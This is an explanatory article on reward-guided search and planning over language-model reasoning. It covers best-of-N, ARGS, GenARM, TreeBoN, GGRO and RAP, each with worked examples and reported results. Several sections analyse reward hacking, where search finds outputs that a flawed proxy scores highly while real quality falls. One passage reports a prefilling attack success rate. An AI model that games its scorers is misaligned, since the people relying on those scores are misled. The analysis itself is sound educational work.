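# Reward-guided search and planning over language-model reasoning

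## How a reward signal can choose among reasoning paths

Reward-guided search methods aim to improve a language model's output without changing the model. The model generates continuations of a text, a second program scores each one, and a search procedure keeps only those with high scores. Researchers have used these methods on mathematics problems, program code, planning puzzles and ordinary chat. In some versions, the model also predicts the situation each step would lead to, and the search uses those predictions to plan ahead, much as a chess program examines future positions.

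Reward scores can guide training as well as search. In *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) contrast training, which adjusts the weights once for all problems, with search, which keeps the weights fixed and looks for the highest-value reasoning trace it can reach for a single problem within a compute budget. Both depend heavily on the score's accuracy. A harder search should find better reasoning where the score tracks quality, but it is also more likely to find traces that the score mistakenly rates highly. Which effect is larger depends on the scorer and the amount of search.

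### Tokens and steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it and repeats.

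Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer on each run. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of inference-time algorithms, distinguishes these token-level rules from what it calls "meta-generation", procedures that call the model many times and use the results. Most reward-guided search is meta-generation, and it depends on the randomness of sampling because there would be nothing to choose among if every run gave the same answer.

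A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this chain of thought, and a prompt as short as "Let's think step by step" can elicit it. The model generates this reasoning like any other text, with each token depending on those before it, so a poor opening makes whatever follows worse. What counts as one step is a convention, and many systems treat a line break as the end of a step. The frozen model that writes the reasoning is called the base model, or policy.

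### Scores learned from comparisons

For arithmetic with a known answer, or code with a test suite, an ordinary program can do the scoring. For most other text nobody has such a program, so developers train a reward model, a second neural network that outputs a number. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers then take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single score r, and adjust the weights to reduce, for each pair,

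loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ),

where x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred response, y₋ the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the Bradley-Terry loss. It comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the chance that a judge prefers one item depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 3 means 95%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

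The people who supply the comparisons often disagree, so a reward model trained on their data approximates a noisy target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two influential projects.

Reasoning also requires scores for unfinished solutions. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. An outcome-supervised value model (OVM) estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. This estimates the solution's *value*, the expected true reward of continuing from that point. Papers often call all these scorers verifiers. Lambert cautions that PRM labels usually record whether a step is correct, and a correct step need not put the solution on the right path.

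The search computes and maximises a proxy reward. This number stands for the true reward, a quality such as correctness or real usefulness that is usually unavailable during the search. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap for any output as its true reward minus its proxy reward. They define reward hacking as optimisation shifting probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy while the true reward degrades. Many writers use the term, or its near-synonym overoptimization, more loosely to include cases where the true reward merely stalls while the proxy keeps rising.

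Wang and colleagues give two reasons why a decent score can fail under strong optimisation. The first is that a single number has to represent many qualities, so very different texts, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can receive the same score. The second is that strong optimisation favours texts unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lambert mentions responses that repeat rare tokens because an accident of training made those tokens raise the score. He also distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, where the measure is right but the examples are too narrow. In overoptimisation the measure is imperfect, and more examples of the same kind may not help.

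Reward hacking can occur without training the language model. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) cites earlier work in which the true reward eventually fell under both reinforcement learning and inference-time search. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from over-steering, which can look similar. In over-steering, the reward pulls the text so far from the base model that the text degenerates and even the proxy reward drops, so a falling proxy reward suggests this failure. Hacking is the likely cause when the proxy reward rises while quality falls, which only an independent measure of quality will reveal.

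### Where the score can act

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, groups the methods by whether they apply the score at each token, at each step, or once the answer is complete.

Token-level search takes the base model's most likely next tokens, scores the text with each one added, and combines that score with the token's probability. This gives very fine control but requires a lot of computation. With ten candidates at each position, a 300-token answer needs 3,000 reward-model evaluations, unless the reward model can score all the candidates in one pass, as some newer designs do. The reward model must also give meaningful scores to unfinished sentences, although a Bradley-Terry model is trained on whole responses.

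Step-level search chooses among reasoning steps instead of individual tokens. In the beam search version, the base model proposes several next steps, a verifier scores them, and the search extends the best few. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a more elaborate method, grows a tree of partial solutions and divides its effort between high-scoring branches and rarely visited ones. The verifier may be a trained value model or the base model itself, prompted to rate the partial solution. Step-level search can discard a bad step before the model builds on it, but the verifier has to predict from a partial solution whether it will lead to a correct answer.

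Best-of-N samples N complete answers independently, then scores each one and returns the highest scorer. If the scorer is a PRM, an answer's score is commonly the product of its step scores or the lowest of them. The procedure is simple, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes it as both widespread and vulnerable to reward hacking. According to Lambert, related techniques often run behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra compute on a query. Best-of-N wastes compute because it finishes all N answers, however badly they start, but it does give the scorer finished text, which is what the scorer was trained to score.

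All three depend on the base model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) states that the method starts from a model that can already produce high-reward responses by chance. Ranking the samples can't supply the right idea if none of them contains it.

### The shared objective

These procedures differ a good deal in their mechanics, yet much of the theory measures them against a single target. Write p for the base model's distribution over answers and q for the distribution of answers that come out after selection. The objective is to choose q so as to maximise

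E_q[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(q ‖ p).

The first term is the average reward of the answers under q. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(q/p) over answers drawn from q. It is zero when q and p are the same and grows as q puts more probability on answers that are rare under p. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from p.

Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty for moving away from the base model, the best distribution q puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This collapse would happen even if the reward were perfect, so it is a different problem from reward hacking. When the reward is imperfect, the penalty also helps by keeping the output near text that is probable under the base model, which is more likely to resemble the reward model's training data.

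The objective has an exact solution:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see this, call the right-hand side t. Substituting its definition turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(q ‖ t). The first part does not depend on q, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when q equals t. So the best distribution is the base distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. A large β leaves the base model almost as it was. As β shrinks towards zero, the highest-scoring answers take everything.

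Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approaches this target distribution by changing the model's weights. Korbak and colleagues observe that decoding-time methods simulate it without changing the weights, most simply by discarding unacceptable samples and drawing again. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cites research on how closely best-of-N approximates the same distribution. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N usually diverge from the original model by different amounts, and Lambert reports much larger KL divergences for reinforcement learning.

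Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that a method can fail in two separate ways. The target can be wrong because r is wrong, or the procedure can approximate the target badly. A better search algorithm improves only the approximation, so if r is wrong, it approximates the wrong target more closely.

### Two openings to one problem

In an invented example, a base model starts its solution with step A with probability 0.7 and with step B with probability 0.3. Solutions that start with A reach the right answer 20% of the time, and those that start with B reach it 60% of the time. A single sample is therefore right with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32.

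Suppose a verifier now picks the opening. If A is better written and the step score rewards good writing, the search always takes A, and accuracy drops to 20%, below the 32% achieved without search. A verifier that scored each step by its true chance of leading to a correct answer would give A 0.2 and B 0.6, take B, and raise accuracy to 60%. A PRM that checked only whether each step was valid might find no error in either opening. It would then leave the choice to chance and accuracy at 32%, even though all its judgments about validity were correct.

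Best-of-4 with a perfect check of the final answer does better than any of these. It fails only if all four samples are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.68⁴, about 79%. That figure is also the pass@4 of the base model, the chance that at least one of four samples is correct, and no method of choosing among four independent samples can beat it. With a flawed final score, the outcome depends on the flaw:

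| Rule for picking among N finished answers | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check of the final answer | 32% | 54% | 79% | 95% |
| Any answer that opens with B, if there is one | 32% | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Any answer that opens with A, if there is one | 32% | 24% | 20% | 20% |

The bottom row shows a small example of reward hacking. Going from one sample to four raises the share of chosen answers with the favoured opening from 70% to over 99%, while accuracy falls by more than a third. At N = 1 the three rules give the same results because there is only one sample to choose. The damage here stops at 20%, but a real reward model can do worse if one of many samples scores very high and is wrong.

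The KL-penalised solution for the same case can be computed with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β set to 0.5. The probability of each correct answer then rises by a factor of e², about 7.4, relative to the wrong ones, and accuracy reaches 78%. Step A still begins 52% of the answers. As β approaches zero, accuracy approaches 100%, but 44% of answers still begin with A because the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The all-correct distribution has a KL divergence from the base model of ln(1/0.32), about 1.14. Forcing every answer to begin with B gives a divergence of ln(1/0.3), about 1.20, and only 60% accuracy. A reliable check of the final answer, if one is available, can therefore produce higher accuracy with less departure from the base model than a perfectly judged first step.

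### Kinds of evidence

Which row of the table a real system resembles is an empirical question, and the available kinds of evidence differ widely in what they can show. Published demonstrations show that a gain is possible with a particular model, scorer and budget. Theory derives what happens to the true reward under stated assumptions about the scorer's errors, but not whether a particular reward model meets those assumptions. Experiments in which the true reward is known, either from an answer key or from a stronger scorer that stands in for human judgement, can track proxy and true reward separately as the search optimizes the proxy more strongly. Comparisons with plain sampling at equal compute test whether the search was a better use of that compute.

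Deliberate attacks on reward models can prove that some bad answers get high scores, but not that an ordinary search would find them. Researchers can also test methods that plan over predicted states by comparing the actual states with those predicted by the world model, which forecasts the next state from the current state and an action. Builders of large systems report which methods they kept and dropped at scale, but often without the controlled comparison that would explain why.

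## Guidance at every token

Scoring the text at every token lets a search intervene as early as possible, but the scorer then has to rate text that has barely begun. *ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) proposed a simple version that later papers use as a baseline. It aims to get chat models to give answers that people prefer without the resources that reinforcement learning requires.

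ARGS writes a single answer. At each position the base model ranks the possible next tokens, and ARGS keeps the k most probable. It appends each of these in turn to the text so far, runs the reward model on the result, and computes

score(v) = log p(v | s) + w · r(s, v),

where s is the prompt plus the text so far, v is the candidate token, p is the base model's probability and w is a weight that the user sets. ARGS appends the token with the highest score and moves to the next position. A variant draws the token at random, with higher scores more likely. When w is zero, the method is ordinary greedy decoding.

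An invented case with three candidates shows what the weight does:

| Candidate | Probability | Reward of extended text | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 1.5 | Score, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 67% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Second | 20% | 2.0 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Third | 8% | 2.2 | −1.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

A small weight leaves the base model's favourite in place. A large one picks an improbable token for a tiny advantage in reward.

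Each new token requires one run of the base model and k runs of the reward model. If both models store intermediate results for earlier tokens, the total work is about k times that of greedy decoding. The slowdown can be much smaller in practice, because the reward model can be smaller than the base model and can process the candidates in parallel. Khanov and colleagues report that generation took 1.9 times as long with k = 10 and a base model of 2.7 billion parameters.

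### What the ARGS experiments measured

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers marked the more helpful and harmless of two chat responses. Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on the preferred responses, then trained a reward model from the fine-tuned model. The reward model matched the workers' choices on 74.58% of validation pairs. They set w = 1.5 and k = 10 because these values gave the highest average reward on validation prompts, and they limited answers to 128 tokens.

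The headline result was a 19.56% rise in average reward over greedy decoding, though the paper's detailed figures, 5.732 and 6.872, imply 19.9%. Both percentages depend on where the reward scale puts zero, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would shrink the same gain to 7%. The difference of 1.14 points is more informative, since a gap of that size between two answers corresponds to a predicted 76% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one.

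However, that prediction comes from the same reward model that guided the decoding. The rise shows that the search found text with a high proxy reward, but not how much of the gain came from better answers rather than from errors by the reward model, which misjudges one pair in four.

Average reward rose with the reward weight w up to a point and then declined. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a large weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole text, and they also saw the answers drift away from the prompt. Because the proxy reward itself fell, this looks like over-steering, but the curve does not show whether reward hacking occurred at smaller weights.

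In a separate test, GPT-4 judged responses to 300 prompts. ARGS won or tied 64.33% of comparisons with greedy decoding, 62.00% with contrastive search (a decoding rule designed to avoid repetition), and 55.33% and 54.33% with two common forms of random sampling. It lost the other 45.67% of comparisons with the second form of sampling, so if more than about 9% were ties, it lost more often than it won.

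Greedy decoding was also a weak baseline. In one published example, its output has the same question about strings of lights twice in a row. ARGS could be repetitive too. Its sample answer about winter gloves has seven sentences that begin "They are also" and calls the gloves durable three times.

On a second dataset, a small reward model guided decoding and a larger one scored the results, and ARGS still beat greedy decoding. This is better evidence than the main experiment, although both reward models were trained on the same kind of comparisons and may share errors.

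### The value of an unfinished text

ARGS applies the reward model to a prefix, meaning a text cut off partway. The KL-penalised objective implies a different score. Its best distribution over complete answers is q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β). To sample from q one token at a time, a decoder needs the probability that q gives to v after s. This is the total probability of all complete answers that begin with s and v, divided by the total for all answers that begin with s:

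q(v | s) = Σ_{y begins s,v} p(y) e^{r(y)/β} ÷ Σ_{y begins s} p(y) e^{r(y)/β}.

The base probability p(y) is a product: the probability of the prefix, times p(v | s), times the probability of everything after v. Taking the first two factors outside the sum leaves an average of e^{r/β} over the base model's own continuations. So define

V(s) = β · log E[ e^{r(y)/β} ], averaged over complete answers y that the base model writes from s.

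The next-token probability then becomes

q(v | s) = p(v | s) · exp( (V(s, v) − V(s)) / β ).

V(s) is the same for every candidate v, so the candidates differ only in log p(v | s) + V(s, v)/β. This is the ARGS formula with w = 1/β and V in place of r. The right score for a prefix therefore depends on the finished answers it is likely to lead to. When β is large, V is close to the average reward of those answers, which is the ordinary value under the proxy reward. When β is small, V approaches the reward of the best answer.

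In the earlier example, with β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, opening A has V = 0.41 and opening B has V = 0.79. Applying the formula to these values and the base probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gives A a 52% share, as before.

Computing V exactly is infeasible for real text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, write out the same sums over continuations and note that the number of terms grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ continuations. A decoder therefore has to estimate V, and r applied to the prefix is a poor estimate unless training made r behave like V.

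### Why prefix scores can be arbitrary

Rashid and colleagues prove that ordinary reward-model training, which minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on full texts, can produce a model that gives prefixes arbitrary scores. The score of a text can be written as the sum of one reward per token. The training data constrain only this total, and many different sequences of token rewards add up to it.

If a two-token answer has a total reward of 1, token rewards of (5, −4) and (0, 1) fit the training data equally well because both produce that total. After the first token, however, the prefix scores are 5 and 0. With w = 1.5, a prefix score of 5 adds 7.5 to the token's log-probability, enough to outrank a token that is 1,800 times as probable but has a prefix score of zero. With (0, 1), the same first token gets no increase. In the extreme case, the whole reward is on the last token, and the decoder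 has no guidance until then.

The theorem concerns what the training loss permits, but a real network may still generalize sensibly from full texts to prefixes. How well it does so has to be tested. Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts, cut most of them short, and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. A reward model trained on full summaries agreed with the people on 50% of pairs cut at a quarter of their length, 43% at half, 50% at three quarters, and 80% when the summaries were complete. This pattern is consistent with the concern the theorem raises, but each percentage is based on at most ten pairs.

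In a translation test, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 31.7 for greedy decoding to 29.4. BLEU was independent of the reward model, but each score had an uncertainty of about 3.5 points, which is larger than the drop.

### Training a scorer for prefixes

To fix this, Rashid and colleagues propose PARGS, which trains on prefixes directly. They cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length, label the prefix from the preferred response as the winner, and apply the usual loss, repeating this for many lengths. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores determines the chance that a response starting with one prefix beats a response starting with the other.

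This removes the freedom to choose between (5, −4) and (0, 1), since the score after the first token now has its own training target. It also brings the score closer to a forecast, but one about continuations in the preference data. The base model may write better or worse continuations from the same prefix.

PARGS also has a theoretical limit. Each prefix length defines its own KL-penalised problem with its own best distribution. Rashid and colleagues show that the probability PARGS gives a token is proportional to the ratio of the best distribution for length i to the best one for length i − 1. These two distributions generally disagree about the tokens they share, so the decoder does not sample from q or from any other single solution of the objective. Rashid and colleagues accept this so that the method runs in reasonable time.

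According to Rashid and colleagues, Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al., 2024) uses the base model to generate rollouts, scores them with a full-text reward model, and trains a separate network to predict the scores from partial texts. Training with squared error pushes such a network's predictions towards the average outcome, which is a proper value but can differ from V. For example, if one prefix always leads to a reward of 1 and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance, both average 1. With β = 0.5, however, their V scores are 1 and 1.66, because V gives extra weight to high rewards. Rashid and colleagues also point out that the value network needs retraining for each new base model, because a new model generates different continuations.

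Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the division into tokens into the reward model itself. Their reward model is a second language model, with next-token probabilities ρ, and the reward of a response is the sum of its log-probabilities:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log ρ(y_t | x, y_{<t}).

ρ is trained on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the two sums scaled by a constant. The decoder draws each token with probability proportional to p(v | s) · ρ(v | s)^{1/β}. One run of each model scores the entire vocabulary, so the method doesn't need a separate run for each candidate.

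Restricting the reward to log-probabilities removes the ambiguity in the two-token example, because probabilities can't exceed 1, so no token can have a log-probability of 5, and a distribution over complete texts fixes the probability of every next token. Xu and colleagues prove that this restriction doesn't reduce expressive power. For any reward r, the function r − log Σ_z e^{r(z)}, where z runs over all responses, is a log-probability and differs from r only by a constant for each prompt. Such a constant changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best distribution.

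Generating token by token still involves an approximation. The exact probability for a token would include one more factor, the sum of p · ρ^{1/β} over all possible continuations, which GenARM leaves out. With β = 1, this factor measures how much the base model's and the reward model's distributions over continuations overlap, so omitting it gives too much weight to tokens after which they overlap little.

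Testing each candidate token with a rollout is much slower. In timings by Xu and colleagues, generating 128 tokens took 7.28 seconds with GenARM, 7.74 with ARGS, and 130.53 with Transfer-Q, which extends ten candidates at every position before scoring them. Transfer-Q stopped each extension after 20 tokens in that test, so its reward model still scored unfinished text.

### Segments and safety costs

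A decoder can also generate a longer piece of text before scoring it. CARDS, a method from 2024, generates a short, semantically complete segment, scores the text so far, and rejects the segment if the score is too low. This works only if responses that score well early on also tend to score well when complete. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) dispute that assumption in *TreeBoN*. They scored the first third of longer responses with an ordinary reward model and found little correlation with the score of the full response, even when the cut came at a natural break.

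TreeBoN therefore takes its partial scores from a language model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs and needs no separate reward model. The reward for each token is the log of the ratio between its probability under the DPO model and its probability under the original model. TreeBoN starts several responses, scores them with a weighted sum of these token rewards, drops the weakest and branches from the best. With the same compute, its answers beat those of best-of-N in about 60% of comparisons on most of the datasets tested and in 65% on a dataset of tutoring questions.

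All these methods use a single score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses two, a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c from a model trained on comparisons of harmfulness. It keeps the KL-penalised objective but requires the average cost not to exceed a limit τ. The standard method of Lagrange multipliers turns this constraint into a penalty with weight λ, and the decoder maximises r − λc. If λ is 2, one extra point of cost cancels two points of reward.

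The budget τ determines the penalty λ, which users have often set by hand in other methods. For any λ, the best distribution is the base distribution reweighted by exp((r − λc)/β), and raising λ never increases its average cost. If the budget is already met at λ = 0, λ stays there. Otherwise, a binary search can find the λ at which the average cost equals τ. To estimate that average, Chittepu and colleagues sample several base-model answers for each prompt in a small calibration set.

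The calculation applies to whole answers. Chittepu and colleagues use it with best-of-N, which approximates the reweighted distribution, but call it a heuristic for token-level decoders because those decoders can't compute the sum over continuations. Among inference-time methods, they report the best results with best-of-N. The budget limits only the average of the cost model's scores, so it allows occasional harmful answers, and a harmful answer that the cost model wrongly scores as safe uses up none of the budget.

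### Following the gradient of the reward

Methods that choose among samples need the base model to produce a good candidate first. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses the reward model to propose tokens as well as to score text. Its method, GGRO, tracks the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and rises as the probability spreads across more tokens. Wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold, GGRO inserts a "nudging token".

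To choose that token, GGRO computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the tokens of a draft. It uses this gradient to estimate how substituting each token in the vocabulary would change the score. The base model continues from the chosen token until the next point of high entropy. GGRO repeats this several times, scores the resulting segments with the reward model and keeps the best. At the preferred threshold, nudging tokens make up about 10% of the text.

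A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but replacing a token is a jump, so the estimates are rough. Lin and Zhang found them noisy. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 95% to 89% when they sampled nudging tokens from the gradient-based probabilities instead of taking the most probable one. Inserting tokens also takes the text beyond what the base model would have sampled. Accuracy is then no longer capped by pass@N, as it is when choosing among samples, but reward models tend to be less reliable on such text.

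### Results with other judges

Much of the evidence for token-level guidance still consists of reward scores and GPT-4's preferences on short chat answers, and the two can disagree. Khanov and colleagues reported a higher average reward for ARGS than for DPO on one dataset, 5.98 against 5.65. On HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 judging, Xu and colleagues found that ARGS won only 24% of comparisons with DPO and lost 71%. GenARM did far better, winning 48% against DPO and losing 45%. The two studies used different models and data, so their ARGS results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to distrust a ranking based on the reward that one of the methods maximised.

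Token-level guidance does not reliably beat simpler selection either. Rashid and colleagues compared PARGS with best-of-10, using GPT-4 as the judge. PARGS won 55% of comparisons on summaries, but on chat it won 36%, tied 11% and lost the rest. In the chat test, PARGS used about 47% more computation than generating one answer from the base model, while best-of-10 used 900% more. Xu and colleagues, however, found that GenARM did better than best-of-16.

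GPT-4 is itself a proxy, and it may share a reward model's taste for long or confident answers. Questions with an answer key avoid that problem. Lin and Zhang ran several methods on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam, with two pairs of base and reward models:

| Method | Accuracy, 8-billion-parameter pair | Accuracy, 3-billion-parameter pair |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 44.1% | 39.5% |
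| ARGS (tokens) | 51.4% | 37.3% |
| CARDS (segments) | 50.3% | 40.1% |
| Best-of-64 | 52.5% | 44.2% |
| GGRO (segments with gradients) | 54.0% | 44.6% |

ARGS raised accuracy by seven points with the larger pair of base and reward models and lowered it by two with the smaller pair, where results varied by about a point between runs. The weaker reward model may explain the difference, but the base model changed too, so the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible. With the smaller pair, accuracy fell to 30.7% under SEA, an earlier method that uses reward gradients to alter the base model's token scores directly.

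The gradient itself contributed little to GGRO's reasoning score; without it, accuracy with the larger pair was still 52.9%. It mattered more for safety. In a test where an attacker supplies the opening words of a harmful answer and the model has to continue, the gradient cut the attack success rate from 38% to 26%.

Lin and Zhang also varied the amount of search on MMLU-Pro. As best-of-N went from 2 to 48 samples, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. GGRO's accuracy rose throughout, but that test stopped at eight refinement rounds. Lin and Zhang attribute the difference to GGRO comparing only a few candidates at a time, which gives it fewer chances to pick an answer with a mistakenly high score.

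## Planning with the language model as its own world model

Token-level decoders score the wording of an answer and keep no separate record of the situation it describes. In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, a model can list five moves without stating where the blocks are after each one. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) proposed Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which has the base model predict and write out the situation after each candidate step. RAP then scores the step and uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which sequences of steps to extend. The game-playing program AlphaZero searches a similar tree, but it computes future positions from the rules of the game, whereas RAP relies on the language model to predict them.

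### One model, two prompts

RAP describes reasoning as a series of states and actions, in which the world model predicts the state that follows each action. Hao and colleagues defined states and actions separately for each of three tasks.

In Blocksworld, a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time until they form the stacks described in the goal. The state lists where each block is and what the hand holds, and each action picks up, puts down, stacks or unstacks one block. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the state holds the values worked out so far, and an action is a sub-question, such as how old someone was four years ago. The world model answers the sub-question and adds the answer to the state. In PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles, the state is a single fact, such as "Fae is a feline". An action picks a rule, such as "Every feline is a carnivore", and the next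 state is the conclusion, "Fae is a carnivore".

RAP uses one frozen language model both to choose actions and to predict the states that follow. The model samples an action a from p(a | s, c), where s is the current state and c is a prompt that shows how to choose steps. It then samples the next state s′ from p(s′ | s, a, c′), using a different prompt c′. A RAP trace therefore alternates between states and actions, unlike an ordinary chain of thought, which contains only actions.

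Because RAP writes out the state, it can drop the earlier moves in Blocksworld and present the rest of the task as a new puzzle that starts from the current arrangement. According to Hao and colleagues, this makes the last few moves of a plan much easier. But a wrong prediction corrupts every step that builds on it.

### Rewards without a reward model

RAP needs no trained reward model. Hao and colleagues describe four rewards, three of which come from the base model itself.

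The action-likelihood reward is the log-probability that the base model gives to a step, so it favours steps the model was already likely to write. For answer agreement, the world model predicts the next state several times, and the reward is the share of predictions that match the most common one. Self-evaluation prompts the model with "Is this reasoning step correct?" and uses the probability that the next word is "Yes". The fourth reward is a task-specific heuristic, which in Blocksworld counts the goal conditions that the predicted state meets and adds a very large bonus when it meets them all.

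Each task used a different mixture. Blocksworld combined action likelihood with the goal count, and PrOntoQA used self-evaluation alone. For GSM8K, Hao and colleagues asked the model whether a sub-question was useful, and combined that score r₁ with the agreement score r₂ as

r = r₁^α · r₂^(1−α).

With α = 0.5, a usefulness score of 0.9 and an agreement score of 0.4 give a reward of 0.6.

These rewards are easy to set up, but they are proxies and can reward mistakes. If a model misreads a question the same way every time, its answers will agree with each other, and it may well approve the mistake when asked to check it. The goal count is computed from the predicted state rather than the real one, so it is less objective than it looks. If the model wrongly predicts that a move puts a block in its goal position, a plan that fails still receives the large bonus.

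### How the tree grows

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. For every action it has tried, it keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in state s. Each iteration has four phases.

Selection starts at the root and moves down the existing tree. At each node, RAP picks the action with the largest value of

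Q(s, a) + w · √( ln N(s) / N(s′) ),

where N(s) counts the visits to the current node, N(s′) counts the visits to the child that action a leads to, and w is a weight. This rule is called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. The first term favours actions that have scored well, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose a node has 10 visits and w is 1. One child has a Q of 0.5 and 3 visits, and another has a Q of 0.6 and 6 visits. Their totals are 0.5 + √(ln 10 / 3) = 1.38 and 0.6 + √(ln 10 / 6) = 1.22, so the search selects the first child, despite its lower Q, because it has fewer visits. If that child's Q stays at 0.5, the search switches to the second child after two more visits to the first, when the totals are 1.20 and 1.24.

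Expansion begins when selection reaches a leaf, a node with no children yet. The base model samples a fixed number of actions there and predicts the state after each. Simulation then continues the reasoning until it ends, generating several candidate actions at each step and following the one with the highest immediate reward. It skips rewards that take a lot of computation, such as answer agreement. Finally, back-propagation uses the rewards collected along the path to update Q for every action on it.

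Hao and colleagues adapted the standard algorithm to work with few iterations. UCT gives an unvisited child an unlimited bonus, so a standard search tries every child once before it returns to any of them. With only 10 or 20 iterations, trying every child would use up most of the search. RAP instead gives unvisited actions a provisional Q value from a reward that takes little compute to calculate, such as self-evaluation.

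For GSM8K and PrOntoQA, Q is the highest average reward of any continuation found so far. A single good path can therefore raise Q, but so can a single overrated one. If three continuations score 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, Q is 0.9 rather than the mean of 0.57, even if the 0.9 is a scoring mistake. The final choice can have the same weakness, since Hao and colleagues found that returning the highest-reward path from any iteration often worked best. When a task needs only a final answer, a variant called RAP-Aggregation combines the answers from several paths, which reduces the dependence on a single score.

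### What RAP achieved in 2023

The main experiments used LLaMA-33B, an open model with 33 billion parameters. For Blocksworld, Hao and colleagues grouped 201 puzzles by the minimum number of moves needed to solve them. The last column below is the average over all the puzzles, with each group weighted by its size.

| Method | 2 moves (30 puzzles) | 4 moves (57) | 6 moves (114) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
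| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| LLaMA-33B, pass@10 | 23% | 7% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% | 48% |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% | 54% |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% | 64% |

One puzzle shows why looking ahead helps. It had two goals, and the plain model achieved the second in its first two moves, which blocked the first goal. The model had no way to go back. RAP made the same mistake in its early iterations, then tried other branches and found a plan that worked.

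On GSM8K the gain was much smaller. RAP answered 48.6% of the questions correctly after ten iterations, compared with 29.4% for a single chain of thought and 46.8% for self-consistency, which takes the majority answer from several sampled chains (here, ten). RAP-Aggregation reached 51.6%. Ten iterations also used far more compute than ten chains, because in each iteration the model proposes several sub-questions and answers them repeatedly to measure agreement.

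Each PrOntoQA question has only two possible answers, so guessing is right about half the time, and checking the proof is a better test than checking the answer. With 20 iterations of search, RAP produced a correct proof for 78.8% of 500 puzzles, against 64.8% for a single chain of thought. A majority vote over 20 chains got 89.8% of the answers right, compared with RAP's 94.2%, but voting on answers doesn't produce a proof to check.

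Hao and colleagues also ran the search with different rewards. On Blocksworld, the success rate was 2% with no reward, 14% with self-evaluation alone, 21% with the goal count alone and 46% with action likelihood alone. Action likelihood and the goal count together gave 88%, and adding self-evaluation raised this to 91%.

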